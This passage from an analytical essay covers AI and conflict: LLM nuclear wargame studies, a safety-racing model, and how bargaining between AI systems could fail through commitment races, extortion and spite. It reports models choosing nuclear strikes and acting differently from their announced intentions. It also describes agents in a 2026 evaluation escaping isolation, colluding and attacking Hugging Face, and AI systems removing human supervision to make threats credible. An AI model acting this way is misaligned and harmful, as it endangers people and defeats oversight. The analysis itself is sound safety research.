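Nuclear strikes made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. The figure was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training, but companies do not normally deploy such models. All five models are now obsolete.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) offers a valuable comparison with human players, who might have escalated too. National-security experts and language models played the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, and agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether they asked it to simulate a discussion among the players or to state the team's actions directly. The study therefore gives only qualified support to later papers that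 cite it as evidence that models are more aggressive than experts. The simulated discussions lacked real interaction between the players, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from it. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position.

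All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so they may also have inflated the figure for tactical nuclear use.

Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. In games without one, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight games. A safety test without time pressure would have missed this. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

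His set-up also pushed the models towards drama by giving the leaders personalities, one of them "unpredictable", and by making the games contests with a winner. Playing a reckless Cold War leader in such a contest is quite different from summarising intelligence for a minister.

Jensen and colleagues, at a Washington think tank and the data company Scale AI, studied only what models would recommend. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and put every prompt to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using a nuclear weapon in as many as 2% of answers.

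The contrast with Payne's results is striking because GPT-5.2 appears in both studies. Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of its games, so the design of the games probably explains much of the rest. Neither figure measures how likely a real adviser would be to recommend a strike.

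The finding about inconsistency seems more solid. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though real differences in doctrine may justify some of that gap. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models the same nine rounds of an escalating crisis and asked them to decide the tenth, varying only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

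The benchmark also shows the risk of reading too much into multiple-choice tests. Two models, GLM and Gemini, declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements in about 70% of answers. When the researchers added the option "None of the above" and reran a few of these prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases, and each time proposed to cooperate under certain conditions. The original test didn't offer conditional cooperation as an answer, though many human negotiators would give it.

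These simulations can show that a model's advice depends on things that should not matter, such as a rerun or the choice of language, but not how much the advice would change what a government does. Rivera and colleagues worry that overloaded officials will carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in effect put the model in charge. Officials might instead stop listening to a model that contradicts itself, in which case a consistent model with bad judgement might be more dangerous than an inconsistent one. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

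To settle this, researchers would need to give human decision-makers AI advice and measure how their choices change. Jensen and colleagues leave that to future work, and they have no human answers to their scenarios. Military systems also come with their own instructions, documents and tools, so they may behave differently from the models in these tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

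AI could also calm a crisis. Better sensors might show that a reported attack is not happening, and better analysis might narrow the gap between two sides' estimates of who would win. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), communication between model players reduced conflict by 22.5 percentage points, though the paper does not treat these players as people. Payne found that good information did not always help. In one game, Gemini identified that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be cover for a real strike, predicted restraint anyway, and lost to a nuclear attack. Human intelligence services have made the same kind of mistake. It is unclear whether AI makes crises safer on balance, and the answer could differ between a system that detects missiles and one that infers intentions.

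### Cyberattacks that look like preparation for war

Spies and saboteurs often break into computer networks in the same way. A country that finds an intruder in its command system may not know whether the intruder is reading messages or preparing to shut the system down on the first day of a war. If AI makes intrusions easier and more frequent, governments will face this uncertainty more often. They could also have less time to resolve it, because an automated attack could move from reading to sabotage within minutes.

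This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. One of the scenarios by Rivera and colleagues began just after one country launched a cyberattack on another. Two models had higher average escalation scores than in the peaceful scenario, and three had lower ones. The confidence intervals overlapped for every model except Llama-2-Chat, whose score rose from 4.4 to 5.8. This is slight evidence against the idea that a cyberattack by itself reliably makes language models escalate. But the countries in this scenario knew an attack had taken place, whereas the dangerous case is one in which they have to guess what an intrusion means.

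The link matters because much of the existential-risk version of the argument depends on it. For cyberattacks on power grids to lead to conflict between great powers, as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, the victim must respond with force against a country that can do the same.

### Expected shifts in power

A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight now, as the bargaining model predicts. AI could create this expectation if one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* points out that AI would also provide new targets. An attacker might do substantial harm by hitting only data centres, and a country that relies on powerful but vulnerable military AI may feel pressure to use it before losing it. Governments could also come into conflict over chips and the factories that make them.

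The simulations are weaker evidence here than they seem. Payne reports that models in his "power transition" games mentioned windows of opportunity closing in every game, and he counts this as strong support for the theory that declining powers fight. But the scenario given to the rising power included the statement that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that statement when explaining its choice. The models applied the logic of preventive war after the prompt had supplied the premise. The important question is whether a real government would believe that premise, which the games can't answer because they assume it.

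Nuclear deterrence is a good reason to doubt that fear of falling behind in AI would lead a country to strike first. A government that bombed the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival would risk nuclear retaliation. A country that can always retaliate with nuclear weapons also has less to fear from falling behind, because even a much stronger rival could not safely attack it.

This defence depends on the forces staying secure. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* warns that AI could undermine second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. AI might, for instance, make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. Deterrence would then be weakest when AI was advancing fastest. Deterrence also does little to stop a leader from responding to a false alarm, because that leader believes an attack has already begun.

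In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. This might mean that deterrence is fragile or, as Payne suggests, that his models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also points out that the human record covers only about 80 years, so it's hard to know how much of our survival is due to deterrence and how much to luck.

### Wars that leaders choose

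Most of these pathways involve a mistake, but the 2026 war with Iran began with a deliberate order from President Trump. If leaders choose war knowingly, safer early-warning systems and steadier advisers will not stop them, and the human-conflict rationale applies to fewer wars than its supporters might hope.

The war also suggests that AI can mislead leaders even when it works as intended. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders mistook speed and scale for military success and were surprised to find they were wrong. Almost nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were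 making the dangerous trip through the Strait of Hormuz.

If Feldstein is right, AI made a war look easier to win than it was, even though the software worked. In the bargaining model, a leader who overestimates the value of fighting will reject settlements that would have been better than war. But this is one expert's reading of the war, and he does not claim that faith in AI caused the decision to attack, which a government might have made even with the weapons of 2003.

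Even with AI, the leaders also faced political consequences from the war. Trump and his vice president acknowledged that it had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections.

### How rivals trade safety for speed

A race can do great damage without a war if the competitors drop precautions to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

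A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's *enmity* towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team's expected value falls to 0.405, and it responds by cutting safety too. With both at 0.9, each again wins half the time, but its expected value is only 0.45.

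Each team gains by cutting safety a little more until both reach 0.5, where each has an expected value of 0.25. If one team cut further to 0.4, its expected value would fall to 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, so neither does. Both teams have now lost half of the expected value they started with, neither is more likely to win, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, the teams settle at a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. If this exceeds 1, they choose full safety. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. A wider spread of capability makes it safer, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins.

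Knowledge changes the result in a surprising way. The formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

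The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities and their own, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is less safe. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, its safety level is only 0.2. If it were more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it.

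Complete ignorance is no longer a realistic option, though. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now know much more about what their own systems can do, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns, where sharing information doesn't change the risk between bitter enemies but lowers it between moderate rivals.

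The percentages mean little outside the model. The model assumes that the race has a single finish line, that the winner takes everything, and that each unit of safety slows a team by a fixed amount. Real companies release one system after another and can learn from small accidents. Some precautions also improve the product, so a team loses nothing by taking them. The direction of each effect still applies to real races, as does the point that careful people can end up in a reckless race that nobody wants.

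### Racing and restraint in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the US government offers a partial test. The company and the military disagreed over the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that the administration announced it would ban Anthropic from government systems hours before the bombing of Iran began. *UI v smrtonosni vlogi* reports that OpenAI then agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, and that a senior defence official said the aim was to cover all lawful uses. Grok was in use by June.

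This is roughly what the race model would predict. A supplier that insisted on limits lost the customer, and less restrictive suppliers took its place, so one company's restraint may have done little to change what the military could do. But Anthropic accepted the loss when it could have given in, so competitive pressure does not decide everything. The military also had six months to phase Claude out under the ban, and its commanders had come to depend on the system so heavily that the government was ready to use its powers to keep it until a replacement was available. Because the dispute was about how a customer could use a finished model, it is weaker evidence about whether developers skip precautions while building one.

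After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September, the US and China made a cautious move towards restraint by announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". The announcements commit both governments to exchange views and set up the channel, but set no limit on what either country may build.

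The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, but stressed that the countries would keep competing. Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen, planned around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December.

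An incident channel is aimed more at the pathways to war than at the race. A leader could use it to ask whether a strange cyberattack or a system malfunction was deliberate, though this would help only if the leader believed the answer. Exchanging testing methods bears more directly on racing. It could make safety easier to achieve, an effect the model leaves out. Judging by the table, if the exchange also revealed how capable each side's systems are, it would help only if hostility between the two countries was moderate.

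Neither measure removes the incentive to cut safety. Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Each team in the race model cuts safety for the same reason.

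## Tracing how bargaining between AI systems could fail

The case for preventing conflict between AI systems depends on a longer chain of events than a race between companies or governments requires. Several powerful AI systems must exist at once and have different goals. They must be able to commit themselves to demands or threats, and some of those demands must be incompatible. At least one system must then carry out a threat and cause enormous harm.

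The first two steps are the easiest to believe. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents that faithfully serve different users to compete as well as cooperate, much as people do. They also expect people to build systems that can make credible commitments, because such systems are useful. An AI system could commit to erasing a secret it has learned, for example, whereas a person can't reliably promise to forget one. In a 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI system might commit itself by deploying a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit.

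Governments have already built cruder devices of this kind. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Hammond and colleagues use it as a warning that a threat nobody can call off is a strong deterrent but a disaster if something triggers it by mistake.

It is harder to see why capable systems would make clashing demands when a fight would cost both of them so much.

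### A demand game

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, must split 100, and each can demand either 60 or 40. If both demand 60, they fight and lose 40 each. If only one demands 60, each gets what it asked for. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | −40 each | 60 for A, 40 for B |
| A demands 40 | 40 for A, 60 for B | 50 each |

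The even split is unstable because either system would gain by raising its demand to 60 while the other stayed at 40. If neither system randomises, the game has two stable outcomes. In each, one system takes 60 and the other backs down. As in Chicken, each system prefers the outcome in which the other backs down.

If nothing settles who should back down, each system may choose at random between demanding 60 and demanding 40. Let q be the probability that B demands 60. Demanding 60 gives A an average of −40q + 60(1 − q), or 60 − 100q. Demanding 40 gives it 40q + 50(1 − q), or 50 − 10q. A is willing to randomise only if the two averages are equal, which happens when q is 1/9. The same reasoning applies to B, so A also demands 60 with probability 1/9. Both demand 60, and therefore fight, in one case out of 81. Each gets about 48.9 on average, slightly less than the 50 from an even split.

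If a fight instead costs each side 940, demanding 60 gives A 60 − 1,000q on average, and q falls to 1/99. The systems fight in one case out of 9,801, and each gets about 49.9 on average. Each fight is much worse than before, but fights are 121 times rarer, so each side loses less to conflict on average.

This result poses a difficulty for the AI-conflict rationale, whose supporters expect losses to grow as AI systems become more powerful. In this game, more destructive weapons make both sides so much more careful that losses fall overall.

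But the game assumes that each system knows how likely the other is to demand 60. If A thinks the chance is below 1/9, it does best by demanding 60 every time. If both systems put the chance at 1/10, both demand 60 and a fight is certain. When each system loses 940 in a fight, the threshold is 1/99, but two systems that put the chance at 1/200 would still fight. Clifton calls this miscoordination, and notes that it can happen even when each agent chooses the best action given its beliefs.

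Higher stakes leave less room for this kind of error and give the systems more reason to check their estimates, but training might still produce estimates that are badly wrong. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating system trained against opponents whose tactics vary too little could become catastrophically overconfident. This would matter most in high-stakes disputes, which may have few precedents in the training data.

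### Harm to others

In the game, the losses from a fight deter A and B because they fall on A and B themselves. If each fight also did 900 units of harm to outsiders, and neither system cared, A and B would still lose only 40 each and would still fight in one case out of 81. The outsiders would lose about 11 units per game on average. If both systems counted the outsiders' loss as their own, each would treat a fight as a loss of 940, and they would fight 121 times less often.

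| Harm to outsiders per fight | Do A and B count it? | Chance of a fight | Average harm to outsiders per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | No | 1 in 81 | 11.1 |
| 900 | Yes, in full | 1 in 9,801 | 0.09 |
| 9,000 | No | 1 in 81 | 111 |
| 9,000 | Yes, in full | 1 in 826,281 | 0.01 |

When the systems ignore outsiders, the average harm rises in proportion to the harm each fight does, but when they count that harm in full, the average never exceeds about 0.28 units, however harmful a fight would be.

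The people who own the systems could be among the outsiders. Clifton distinguishes conflict that is costly by an AI system's own standards from conflict that is costly by ours. The two usually overlap because a war that destroys resources leaves less for everybody. But a system that doesn't value human lives or the welfare of digital minds would not count harm to them as a cost of fighting.

This exception matters most for s-risks, because the victims would mostly be beings with no part in the negotiation, such as minds that one side creates to make them suffer. The scale of their suffering would not by itself make the conflict less likely. The demand game therefore offers some reassurance about wars that ruin both sides, but much less about s-risks.

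However, a threat to hurt outsiders works only if the target cares about them, so at least one side takes that harm into account.

### Extortion

An extortionist threatens to do harm that it would otherwise have no reason to do. Clifton treats carrying out such a threat as a failure of bargaining. Doing the harm uses the threatener's resources and may lead to retaliation or legal action, and by then the target has already refused.

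Suppose a threatener demands 10 from a target. If the threat is carried out, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 5. If the threatener cannot commit to carrying out the threat, the target should refuse, because the threatener would only lose 5 by carrying it out after a refusal. If the threatener can commit, the target does better to give up the 10.

But the target may have secretly committed itself to refusing all threats. If the threatener thinks the probability of this is r, it expects to gain 10(1 − r) − 5r by making the threat, which is positive whenever r is below 2/3. A threat can therefore be worthwhile even when the target will probably refuse, and the threatener carries out the harm each time the target refuses. If AI reduced the threatener's loss from carrying out the harm from 5 to 1, threats would be worthwhile for any r below 10/11.

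The threatener's calculation leaves out the 100 units of harm to the target. It would be the same if the threat involved a million times as much suffering, as long as that suffering were no harder for the threatener to produce. A larger threat might even look better to the threatener, since the target would have more reason to give in. In the demand game, a worse conflict gave both parties more reason to avoid it, but here only the target cares about the added harm.

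Human societies limit extortion partly by limiting what people can commit to. Clifton points out that the law typically doesn't allow someone to publicly ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. An AI system that could rewrite itself or build a successor might not need a court to make its threats believable. Better ways to make commitments would also help ordinary criminals. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the files.

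The obvious defence against threats is to commit in advance to never giving in. Miller and colleagues think an AI system might rewrite its goals to make this commitment, and its goals would then depend partly on how other agents had chosen to deal with it. A threatener that learns of the commitment before making its own has no reason to make the threat. But if it has already committed to punishing a refusal, the target still refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first.

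### Commitment races

In the demand game, a system can gain by committing first. If A visibly locks in a demand for 60 before B chooses, B can either accept 40 or start a fight and lose 40. B should accept, which gives A 10 more than an even split would.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how bargaining can fail when two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done, so both can lock in their demands before either has seen the other's.

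Suppose A thinks that if it waits, B will commit first and leave it with 40. If A commits now, B will see this in time and back down with probability s. A then expects 60s − 40(1 − s), which is more than 40 when s is above 0.8. If A would lose 940 in a fight instead of 40, s must be above 0.98. A worse fight still makes A more cautious, but only by raising how sure A must be that it is ahead. If both systems are 99% sure that they are first, both will commit, and they are certain to fight.

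Waiting would often give the systems better information, but in a race, a system that waits is at a disadvantage. A system could therefore bind itself while it still understands little about bargaining or about who else it might meet, and a more capable successor would inherit the consequences. In one of the Center's examples, two systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share whatever happens. The other demands 80% and has set up a doomsday device to go off if it is refused. The device goes off because the demands add up to 130% and can't both be met.

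Each system could try to prevent this with an escape clause, promising to demand 60 unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center doubts that this would always work, because each side may worry that the other will see the clause and exploit it by demanding more. Each would then have a reason to keep its demand unconditional.

Whether greater openness would help is also unclear. Clifton observes that a country under close watch would find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, so its rival would be less likely to unknowingly make a conflicting commitment. But a driver in a game of chicken gains from throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver can see it. Openness can therefore prevent accidental clashes while also making commitments more attractive.

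Human supervision might slow a race down, since a person who can cancel a commitment can correct a mistake. But a commitment that someone can cancel is less credible, so a party that wants to be believed has a reason to remove the supervision. Even when people can step in, they sometimes don't. Hammond and colleagues cite a US missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but chose to trust it.

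### Disagreement about what is fair

Two systems could also fail to reach a deal when both sincerely want a fair one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a composer, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

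Someone who wants the largest total payoff would choose Bach, which yields 5, compared with 4 for Stravinsky. Someone who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible would choose Stravinsky. A third rule, from the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two payoffs. It favours tossing a coin, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5 and their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either composer.

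All three rules are impartial, meaning that swapping the players would not change the result. Impartiality rules out some selfish demands. For example, no impartial rule favours payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. But it often leaves several reasonable answers, and each side may train its system on a different one. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They imagine two companies that train negotiating systems separately and never discuss which rule to use.

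To test how much this matters, they trained simple agents in four environments. Two of these, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game in which players collect coins, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were a repeated version of the Bach or Stravinsky game above and a new coin game in which two kinds of coin appear together. Both players must step on a cooperation coin at the same time to collect it, while only the player of the same colour can collect a disagreement coin. Always taking the cooperation coins gives the highest total, but one player gains more from them than the other. A rule that favours equality would sometimes let the poorer player take a disagreement coin.

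The researchers then compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. In the first two environments, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the two bargaining environments, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together when both sides followed the same fairness rule, and much worse when they followed different ones. In the new coin game, some agents also treated following a different fairness rule as cheating and punished it.

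Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable rules. If the agent sees that its opponent is following a different rule, it picks again from its set and punishes only behaviour it still counts as cheating. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

But a flexible agent can be exploited. Suppose the first player will accept either the highest total or the most equal outcome, and the second will accept only the most equal one. They choose Stravinsky, and the first player gets 2 when it might have had 4. If the first player had been just as inflexible, both would have got nothing. Stastny and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between robust cooperation, which survives an encounter with a different norm, and protection against opponents who refuse to compromise. If inflexibility leads to better outcomes,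 each side also has a reason to limit its own flexibility before negotiations begin, which restarts the commitment race.

These agents were very simple and had full knowledge of each other's rewards. The flexible ones chose from a short list of rules written by the researchers. Real negotiators would hide some of what they want, and might describe a selfish demand as a principle. But they might also be able to discuss which principle to use, which these agents could not. The experiments are good evidence that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor predictor of whether a system can handle a dispute over fairness. We can't infer from them how often advanced systems would fail to resolve one.

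### Spite and other habits from training

In the examples so far, neither side has aimed to hurt the other for its own sake, but training could produce agents that do. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3 gains 2 points relative to that opponent. A developer who keeps the agents with the best relative scores will tend to select agents that do this. Clifton compares this to work in evolutionary game theory on how natural selection can favour spite.

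Moderate spite makes fights much more likely in the demand game. Suppose each system counts half of the other's losses as its own gains, and half of the other's gains as its own losses. If each side loses 40 in a fight, each system's probability of demanding 60 rises from 1/9 to 1/3, so they fight in one case out of nine. If each side loses 940, they fight in one case out of 1,089. Spite makes fights nine times as likely in both versions, though the systems still fight less often when they would lose more. If each system instead counts more than 0.8 of the other's losses and gains this way, and each side loses 40 in a fight, both always prefer to demand 60, so they always fight.

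Clifton thinks the most extreme traits of this kind are quite unlikely. One is pure spite, in which an agent tries to make another as badly off as possible. Another is unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents with different preferences would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to. Milder traits can still make a fight more likely. For example, an agent that likes to gamble will be more willing to risk the losses from fighting.

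Systems could also pick up these traits from people. Hammond and colleagues mention people's tendencies to see every negotiation as a contest over a fixed prize and to consider whatever benefits them fair. A system that infers its user's preferences from their behaviour might copy a grudge that the user would disown on reflection.

The prospect of punishment often sustains cooperation, so developers cannot simply train AI systems never to retaliate. But punishment should be no harsher than necessary. Baumann notes that in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, forgiving versions of Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, can do better than the strict version. With the strict version, a single defection can set off a long series of retaliations.

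### Experiments with language models

Experiments on language models cover parts of this chain but provide little evidence about its most distinctive step, in which AI systems make commitments they can't take back.

Payne's nuclear crisis games come closest to testing threats. If we treat the games as bargaining, the models were very bad at it, since none ever made a concession. But the models didn't have to carry out the threats they announced, and playing to win probably made concessions less attractive.

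In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, conflict dropped when models could communicate, which is some reason for optimism. If talking helps, some of the conflict was probably due to poor coordination, and more capable negotiators might avoid it. It is less clear that talking would help when one side gains by refusing to listen.

One earlier experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe tested whether language models could show restraint when managing shared resources. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models in three scenarios: fishing in a lake, grazing animals on common land and limiting industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues connect this result to earlier research in which one agent's overuse led others to take more too.

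Vallinder and Hughes (2024) placed groups of Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini agents in a repeated social dilemma over several generations and let later agents inherit successful strategies. The Claude groups cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. The GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and the Gemini groups were erratic and often fell below 60%.

Newer systems have since replaced these models, so the rankings matter little now. But the differences between them suggest that models of roughly similar ability can have quite different tendencies to cooperate. Greater capability may therefore not be enough to make a system cooperative. The agents didn't have to divide a prize under threat in either experiment, so the results are better evidence about the tragedy of the commons, in which everybody overuses a shared resource, than about extortion or commitment races.

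The Center on Long-Term Risk now plans to study commitments more directly by testing when models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. The tests would begin with conversations and later cover negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The Center also intends the tests to support its work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off.

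The best-known incident involving many AI agents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and many of them joined the attack. This showed that AI agents can coordinate in ways their developers did not intend. It was not a bargaining failure, since the agents were not fighting one another over demands they couldn't agree on.

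If anything, the incident is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, in which AI systems cooperate when people don't want them to. It might be slight evidence against the idea that AI agents will struggle to work together. But these agents were working on closely related tasks for the same developer, so we can learn little from it about how agents with opposed goals would behave.

### Would capable systems settle?

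Perhaps the most natural objection is that systems smart enough to cause a catastrophe would also be able to avoid one. Fighting wastes resources, and advanced systems may have better tools than people for exchanging information and making promises. Rivals in nature and human history also often end up trading or keeping their distance.

A fairly simple rule removes the reward for greedy demands. Clifton mentions a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for agents with different standards of fairness. In the demand game, it works roughly as follows. If B thinks an even split is fair and A demands 60, B agrees with a probability just below 0.9 and otherwise fights. A then expects slightly less than 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50, so it gains nothing by demanding more than its fair share.

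The rule works well against a greedy opponent that understands it. It works less well if A sincerely believes that it deserves 60 and won't back down, because the two will then fight slightly more than one time in ten. If a fight costs 940, B can make greed unprofitable by refusing only slightly more than one time in a hundred, but even a one per cent chance of conflict would be far too high in a dispute that could produce an s-risk.

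Similar systems might also find it easier to cooperate. If A and B are near-copies, each might reason that the other will probably make the same choice. If both demand 40, each gets 50, and if both demand 60, each gets −40, so both should demand 40. Hammond and colleagues think many agents may run on a small number of underlying models, which would make encounters between near-copies common. But two near-copies that don't reason this way may make the same mistake at the same time.

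The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that a system could avoid being pressured by another's commitments by making its own before simulating the other system. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends the narrower claim that if both sides race and their demands overlap a little, the proposed solution might stop the overlap from escalating into disaster.

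The objection is still strong. It makes frequent, pointless wars between mature superintelligences look unlikely, at least when they would be harmed themselves. It is weaker for early systems that can make binding threats before they understand those threats, and for threats whose victims have no say. Clifton adds that even very advanced civilisations might be too complex to assess one another. If they can only find out how willing another civilisation is to fight by running simulations that take a lot of resources, some uncertainty could remain however intelligent both sides are.

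### Might one system dominate?

Bargaining between AI systems requires at least two systems with real power. *The Polarity Problem* examines whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. If a single system gains control early, most of the conflicts described here will never happen. Clifton notes that one might expect such early control to be more likely if AI capabilities advance in sudden jumps.

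Even if one AI system would eventually dominate, rivals may fight over which one it will be. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's doomsday example, two systems are negotiating over the values of a single successor, so their dispute would occur before that successor dominates. When the winner is expected to take everything, committing early also becomes more valuable, and the weaker side has a reason to act before it loses its remaining power.

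The objection should therefore lower our estimate of the risk, but not to zero. How much lower depends on whether one system would become dominant before threats could be made. A system that was far ahead from the start would have no rival to bargain with. If two or three companies stayed within months of each other, the dangerous period could last much longer.

### What can present models tell us?

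Today's language models might also be a poor guide to how future AI systems will bargain. They imitate human negotiators, often play roles that researchers assign them, and usually cannot make binding commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is unclear how well evidence from current systems will transfer to future ones, and it thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

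This is a good reason not to estimate the probability of catastrophe from current experiments. We can't infer from a model's bad bargaining today that its successors will also bargain badly, or from its cooperation in a simple game that they will handle extortion well.

The causes of failure may outlast any particular model. Developers can still reward a much more advanced system for outperforming others, and separately trained systems can still follow different ideas of fairness. We would therefore learn more from experiments that vary one of these causes at a time than from ranking models by how much they cooperate. A useful test might compare two copies of the same model, one rewarded for its own score and the other for beating its opponent, and check whether any spite persists after further training.

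Current models could also affect later bargaining through the advice they give. If developers rely on that advice when deciding what later systems may commit to, a model's mistake could persist after the model is replaced. The Center reports that, in its experience, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context. This evidence is anecdotal, and models may soon improve, but that would not fix an irreversible commitment already made on bad advice.

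## Estimating what research is worth under each rationale

A funder who finds both rationales plausible still has to decide how much to spend on each. One way to compare them is to estimate the expected harm that a given amount of research would prevent under each rationale. This is the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity and by the share of it that the research would avert.

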